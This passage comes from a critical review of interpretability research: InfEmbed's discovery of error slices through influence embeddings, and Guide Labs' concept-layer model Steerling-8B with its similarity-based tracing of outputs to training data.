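InfEmbed won in eight of the nine settings. Wang and colleagues add that its slices were more coherent in all 1,219 cases where it beat Domino. But they measured coherence with the same quantity that InfEmbed's clustering minimises, so this result is unsurprising.

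The benchmark has problems too. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the 886 publicly available dcbench settings, all of them natural images, and found that models did better on some of the supposedly difficult slices than they did overall. They therefore kept only the worst slice in each setting. In their tests, Domino scored 0.53 on rare classes, 0.36 on correlations and 0.52 on wrong labels, compared with 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 in the 2023 paper. These differences are about as large as many of InfEmbed's leads, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

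The second benchmark, SpotCheck, uses synthetic images in which a model has to detect a square. The benchmark's designers control features such as the background and the object's colour to create blind spots, which are combinations of features on which the model fails. InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, a method that clusters a two-dimensional summary of the model's last layer together with the model's confidence. InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, 15% compared with 7%.

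Neither difference is reliable. The paper follows each result with a number in brackets, presumably its uncertainty. This number is 9 percentage points for InfEmbed's discovery rate, which is more than its lead over PlaneSpot, and 62 points for its false discovery rate. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered little, since two alternatives to K-means found 92% and 89% of the blind spots.

### Slices in ImageNet and news stories

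Ordinary datasets have no list of correct slices, so the evidence from them is mainly examples. Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed-Rule on a ResNet-18 model that classifies ImageNet photos into 1,000 categories with 69.8% accuracy. Using the thresholds of 25 images and 40% accuracy, it found 25 slices containing 954 images in total. The model classified 34.9% of those images correctly.

Those slices contain about 620 errors, but it is unclear what share of the model's mistakes this is, because the paper gives two different sizes for the test set. The main text describes 5,000 images, in which case the slices would cover about 41% of the errors. The appendix describes 50 images in each of the 1,000 categories, or 50,000 in total, which would reduce the share to 4%.

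One slice consisted mostly of sidewinders, which the model often mistook for horned vipers, and its strongest opponents were photos of horned vipers. Another slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents came from several categories, but all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. This is the paper's best example of what clustering by influence can add, because a method that groups photos by general appearance would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

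To keep things simple, Wang and colleagues searched for opponents in the test set rather than the training set. They argued that this was acceptable because ImageNet's training and test images come from the same distribution. The clock photos therefore suggest what kind of training image might have caused the errors, but the search didn't identify any image the model had learned from.

The second dataset, AGNews, contains news stories in four categories: world, business, sport, and science and technology. A BERT language model misclassified 475 of the 7,600 test stories. InfEmbed divided the stories into 25 slices, nine of which had at least ten stories and an accuracy of 10% or less. The model classified 3% of the 452 stories in those nine slices correctly, so the slices contained about 92% of its errors.

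In one slice, the model classified all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries such as Nigeria. Another slice had 139 stories on subjects such as Intel's profits. Most were labelled science and technology, but the model usually classified them as business, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong.

With four categories, there are only 12 ways to mistake one for another. Sorting the errors by true and predicted category might have produced similar groups without influence scores, and would have been a useful comparison. ImageNet's 1,000 categories allow 999,000 such mistakes, so clustering is more useful there.

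### The planted signal in bone-age X-rays

Only one of the case studies tested whether opponents reveal a known cause. The task was to sort X-rays into five age groups. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group and left the test images unchanged. A model that had learned to rely on the mark should fail on mid-puberty test images.

They trained a model for each type of mark, and InfEmbed-Rule found two bad slices for each model. The worst slice was mostly mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the mark.

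Because every mid-puberty training image carried the mark, this test can't distinguish the effect of the mark from the effect of the label. An algorithm that chose opponents only because they belonged to the mid-puberty group would have produced the same 80%. Marking only half of the group would have separated the two explanations, since marked images should then appear among the opponents more often than unmarked ones if the mark mattered.

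There is still some reason to take the result seriously. In the last-layer formula, the first factor is never negative for two examples with the same label, and the second is never negative in a standard ResNet. Training images from the same group should therefore be proponents, and the opponents should come from the groups the model wrongly chose, as the horned vipers did. Finding so many mid-puberty images among the opponents is unusual, and a misleading mark could explain it. But the inverse Hessian and gradients from earlier layers can also change a score's sign, so the result isn't conclusive.

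### Limits and later work

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. InfEmbed can find an error only if the test set contains examples of it, so a hospital with no X-rays from a new scanner would learn nothing about how its model handles them. And although the method produces a list of opponents, a person still has to work out which of their features caused the problem. With a small set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, the researchers noted that a layperson might struggle to see how the clusters differed, so they compared the clusters using the dataset's records of other diseases.

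*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second limitation by using models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use them to classify the input. It groups errors that involve similar mistakes about concepts and identifies the concepts most responsible for each group. But it works only with models built this way, whereas InfEmbed can be applied to an ordinary classifier. Training these models also requires concept labels, which may come from experts or automated methods.

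The benchmark results date from 2023, and later studies have done little to update them. Yu and colleagues describe InfEmbed but don't test it. Konforti and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons, and so does *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to finding and outlining objects within images. All three compare their methods with Domino, possibly because it is convenient to run. Domino needs no gradients or Hessian, and it processed 3,056 images in 1.3 seconds in Yu and colleagues' tests.

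Yu and colleagues also measure coherence differently. They link each test example to its ten nearest neighbours in a representation such as CLIP's, and consider a slice coherent if many of the links fall within it. Slices whose members look alike therefore score well, while the mixture of snakes and clocks would probably score poorly even if its errors shared a cause. The measure is useful for finding slices that are easy to describe, but it doesn't test whether a slice meets the definition in the 2023 paper.

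However, they checked whether their slices helped to improve a model, which the 2023 case studies did not. Their method found that a chest X-ray model did badly on ill patients X-rayed from the front and healthy patients X-rayed from the side. Retraining with more images of those kinds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 70%, compared with 50% after adding the same number of random images. A similar test of InfEmbed would be to remove a slice's opponents, retrain the model and check whether the errors became less common.

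The Hessian's contribution to the grouping is also uncertain. adebayoj's code page describes the gradient-only baseline in the separate InfEmbed package as effective. When Choi and colleagues clustered training examples to improve estimates of a group's influence, using plain gradients instead of curvature-weighted distances cut the clustering time from 59 seconds to 0.3 in one test, with almost no change in accuracy. They still used curvature to calculate the influence, and their models were small. If the same holds for clustering test errors, InfEmbed could form its slices without the Hessian and compute it only to find their opponents.

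## Guide Labs and the tracing of outputs to training data

Influence functions, TracIn and InfEmbed are all methods for explaining models that developers trained only to make good predictions. Guide Labs considers such explanations unreliable and argues that developers should instead build models that can explain themselves. Adebayo makes this case in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence*, which compares the usual approach to "reading tea leaves".

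Part of the evidence comes from a test of fifteen methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a model's prediction. The highlighted regions still looked plausible after researchers replaced the last layer of an image model with random numbers. Adebayo makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people try to interpret. Random autoencoders matched trained ones on several tests, and retraining them from a different random seed produced different features. Adebayo blames the models more than the tools, because ordinary training doesn't organise a model's knowledge in the way the tools assume.

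Guide Labs adds in its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, that two equally accurate models can work differently inside and give contradictory explanations. But the report contains little about influence functions. The June 2026 version, bylined "Guide Labs Team", announces a critique of them alongside the other tools but includes only later remarks that the scores can be brittle and that the inverse Hessian is impractical at this scale. The doubts about influence scores come mainly from other researchers' retraining and random-seed experiments, described earlier.

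### The link to Wang's work

Guide Labs' list of its team's work includes the 2023 error-discovery paper and *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, from the same year. Disparity metrics measure how differently a model performs for different groups of people, and Guide Labs summarises the second paper as a way "to attribute a model's bias to its training data". The company also hopes its new systems will make it easier to find the causes of wrong outputs and notice when a model relies on misleading signals. Wang and colleagues had the same aim when they planted marks in the bone-age X-rays.

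The documented link is therefore a shared author, Adebayo, and a shared interest in tracing faults to data. Whether any of Wang's methods carried over can only be inferred, and the evidence is mostly against it. The June version of the technical report doesn't cite the 2023 paper, and it cites Captum only in a remark about methods that score the words of a prompt. The company's language model doesn't use influence embeddings to trace its outputs.

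### Labelling the training data with Atlas

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. To train it, Guide Labs needed text labelled with concepts, which can be topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, or features of style, such as sarcasm. It built a system called Atlas to produce the labels.

The company's researchers began with 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. A language model suggested tags for every chunk, 14 million different ones in all. The researchers clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and ran it over the whole training set, about 11 billion chunks.

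They also checked whether the concepts made sense to people. Annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept, and judged that these formed a recognisable idea 55% of the time and were incoherent 17% of the time. For 34 concepts, annotators also rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other annotators suggested.

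The names are good, at least for the small sample tested, but the labels on individual chunks are less reliable. A language model rated the predicted concepts' relevance to new text at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant the concept was moderately present.

### The concept layer

Steerling-8B writes by filling in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary language model passes h straight to a final layer that scores every possible token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

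h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the Atlas concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 101,000 other concepts that the model learns during training and that have no names in advance. The remainder is ε.

Because the final layer is linear, a token's score is the sum of the three parts' scores, and k's share splits further among individual concepts. Suppose the token "risk" scores 5, and the concept "Risk and Danger" has an activation of 0.5 and a vector whose dot product with the token's weights is 4. The concept contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, so removing it and holding everything else fixed lowers the score to 3.

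The sum is always exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless and ε accounted for the whole sum. The concepts' share of the total size of the three contributions is more useful. Guide Labs puts this share at 87.6% on text the model hadn't seen, counting named and discovered concepts together. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the Guide Labs Team's release post, adds that dropping the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

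Guide Labs trains the model to make its concept activations match the labels. In a comment headed *Steerling-8B*, posted in *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus warned that this training could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. There is no known reply from the company.

The steering experiments in the technical report partly address this objection. The company's researchers added a concept's vector to the hidden states as the model wrote, then had a language model rate how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.03 to 1.07, and to 1.25 after further training that included steering, so the vectors clearly affect what the model writes. Their names may still be misleading, since a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender. The researchers give this example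 and use training methods meant to discourage the problem, which they call leakage.

Guide Labs has also used the concepts to block harmful answers. According to its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), another post credited to the team, controlling the concepts cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 80% to 29%, a better result than fine-tuning a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrected examples. But one of the techniques copies the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that", and the post doesn't report how often the controlled model refuses harmless requests.

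### Tracing one answer

In an example from the technical report, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling-8B answers with a list of considerations. For one chunk of the answer, the system lists the concepts that contributed most, including "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". It also returns three training passages about investing, each with a similarity of 0.96.

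Guide Labs prepares for that search before training Steerling-8B. As the Atlas labelling model processes each chunk of training text, it produces an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Guide Labs saves these embeddings and compresses each one from 4,096 bytes to 64, so the index for 11 billion chunks takes up 808 GB. The index contains no gradients, checkpoints or other records of Steerling-8B's training, so the company could have built it without training the model.

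To trace a chunk of an answer, the system runs the chunk back through Steerling-8B and averages the hidden states of its tokens, which gives 4,096 numbers. A different model produced the embeddings in the index, so a small network called the transducer converts these numbers into 1,024 that are comparable with those embeddings. The system then searches the most promising parts of the index and returns the closest passages, with their similarity scores and sources.

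Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, presented an invitation-only chat platform that uses this search. Clicking a chunk of an answer brings up its concepts and the most similar training chunks. The February demonstration was coarser and showed how a chunk's concepts were spread across sources such as Wikipedia. Users can also strengthen or suppress concepts. Plant and Guo suppressed "Person-Role Nouns" to make a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral, and suggested that this should increase confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. However, the example shows only a change in wording, and they didn't test any hiring decisions.

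### Why a similar passage may not be an influential one

The search finds passages with similar meanings by comparing only their embeddings, not their concept labels. Passages with shared concepts still tend to have similar embeddings, because the embeddings come from the model that assigns the labels. The search doesn't estimate influence, and Guide Labs writes in its technical report, "We do not claim training influence". The company nevertheless calls the result training data attribution.

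The company's posts have often implied that the documents it retrieves influenced the model's output. Adebayo writes that Steerling-8B can reveal which documents "drove" an output, and *Alignment Without Retraining* refers to documents that "shaped" it, although the same post describes a search for the documents closest in meaning. One of its examples pairs the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th president with an article about Abraham Lincoln. Guide Labs concludes that the model's knowledge of presidents comes from overlapping political and historical coverage. Finding a related article isn't evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true.

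Another difficulty is that Guide Labs trains the transducer to produce, for each chunk, the embedding that the labelling model would give the same text. If it always succeeded, the search would return the same passages for a given sentence whether Steerling-8B, another company's model or a person had written it. The better the transducer works, the less the results depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Adebayo's essay rejects explanations that can't distinguish a trained model from a broken one, and by a similar standard this search explains the text more than the model.

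Similarity scores also can't identify opponents, the passages that made an output less likely, because a passage that scores 0.96 could have made the output either more or less likely. Duplicates are another problem, because every copy of a repeated passage ranks equally high even if removing one would change almost nothing.

Similarity may be enough for some purposes. If a model outputs someone's phone number and the search finds only one page containing it, that page is a likely source, and the finding could help with a privacy or copyright complaint.

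The technical report gives one accuracy figure for the search. When the researchers queried the index with 1,000 of its own chunks, the system returned the original chunk in its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This measures how much accuracy the index loses through compression. It doesn't test the transducer, because the queries were already in the index.

No one is known to have tested the tracing by retraining a model without the passages it finds. Retraining the full-size model would be expensive, since its main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. But Guide Labs has also trained models that have the same kind of concept layer and main networks of only about 10 million parameters. It could retrain one without the retrieved passages, retrain another without random passages on the same topics, and compare the outputs. Outside researchers would find this harder, because Guide Labs'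 public software package doesn't directly support training data attribution.

A separate project at the company is closer to the question that influence functions address. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) introduced a family of language models designed to identify the training samples behind each predicted token. The models have between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and tracing a prediction takes no more computation than generating a token. Their validation loss and benchmark results stayed within 5% of those of ordinary versions. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture based on prototypes to make the influence of training data traceable, since ordinary models spread it across their parameters. Even with this design, only an experiment that removes data can establish whether the identified samples mattered.

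### The cost in capability

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. According to the technical report, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 7B by an average of 3.4 points across seven benchmarks, but only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it scored 44.4% to LLaMA2's 13.1%. LLaMA2 was ahead by an average of 1.2 points on the other six. Steerling-8B had scored only 14.0% on GSM8K before a further round of training with more mathematics and code.

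These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data, design and amount of training. To measure this, the company's researchers trained smaller models with and without the layer. They conclude that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. However, the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B, and the report includes no 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the layer, so the effect at full size is an extrapolation. The trend in the small models is also hard to interpret, because the fixed list of concepts takes up most of the parameters in the smallest ones and makes them perform worse than they otherwise would.

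Removing the remainder, ε, would make every prediction depend entirely on concepts. The researchers tried this in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the remainder. They kept the remainder in Steerling-8B, so concepts still can't fully explain each prediction.
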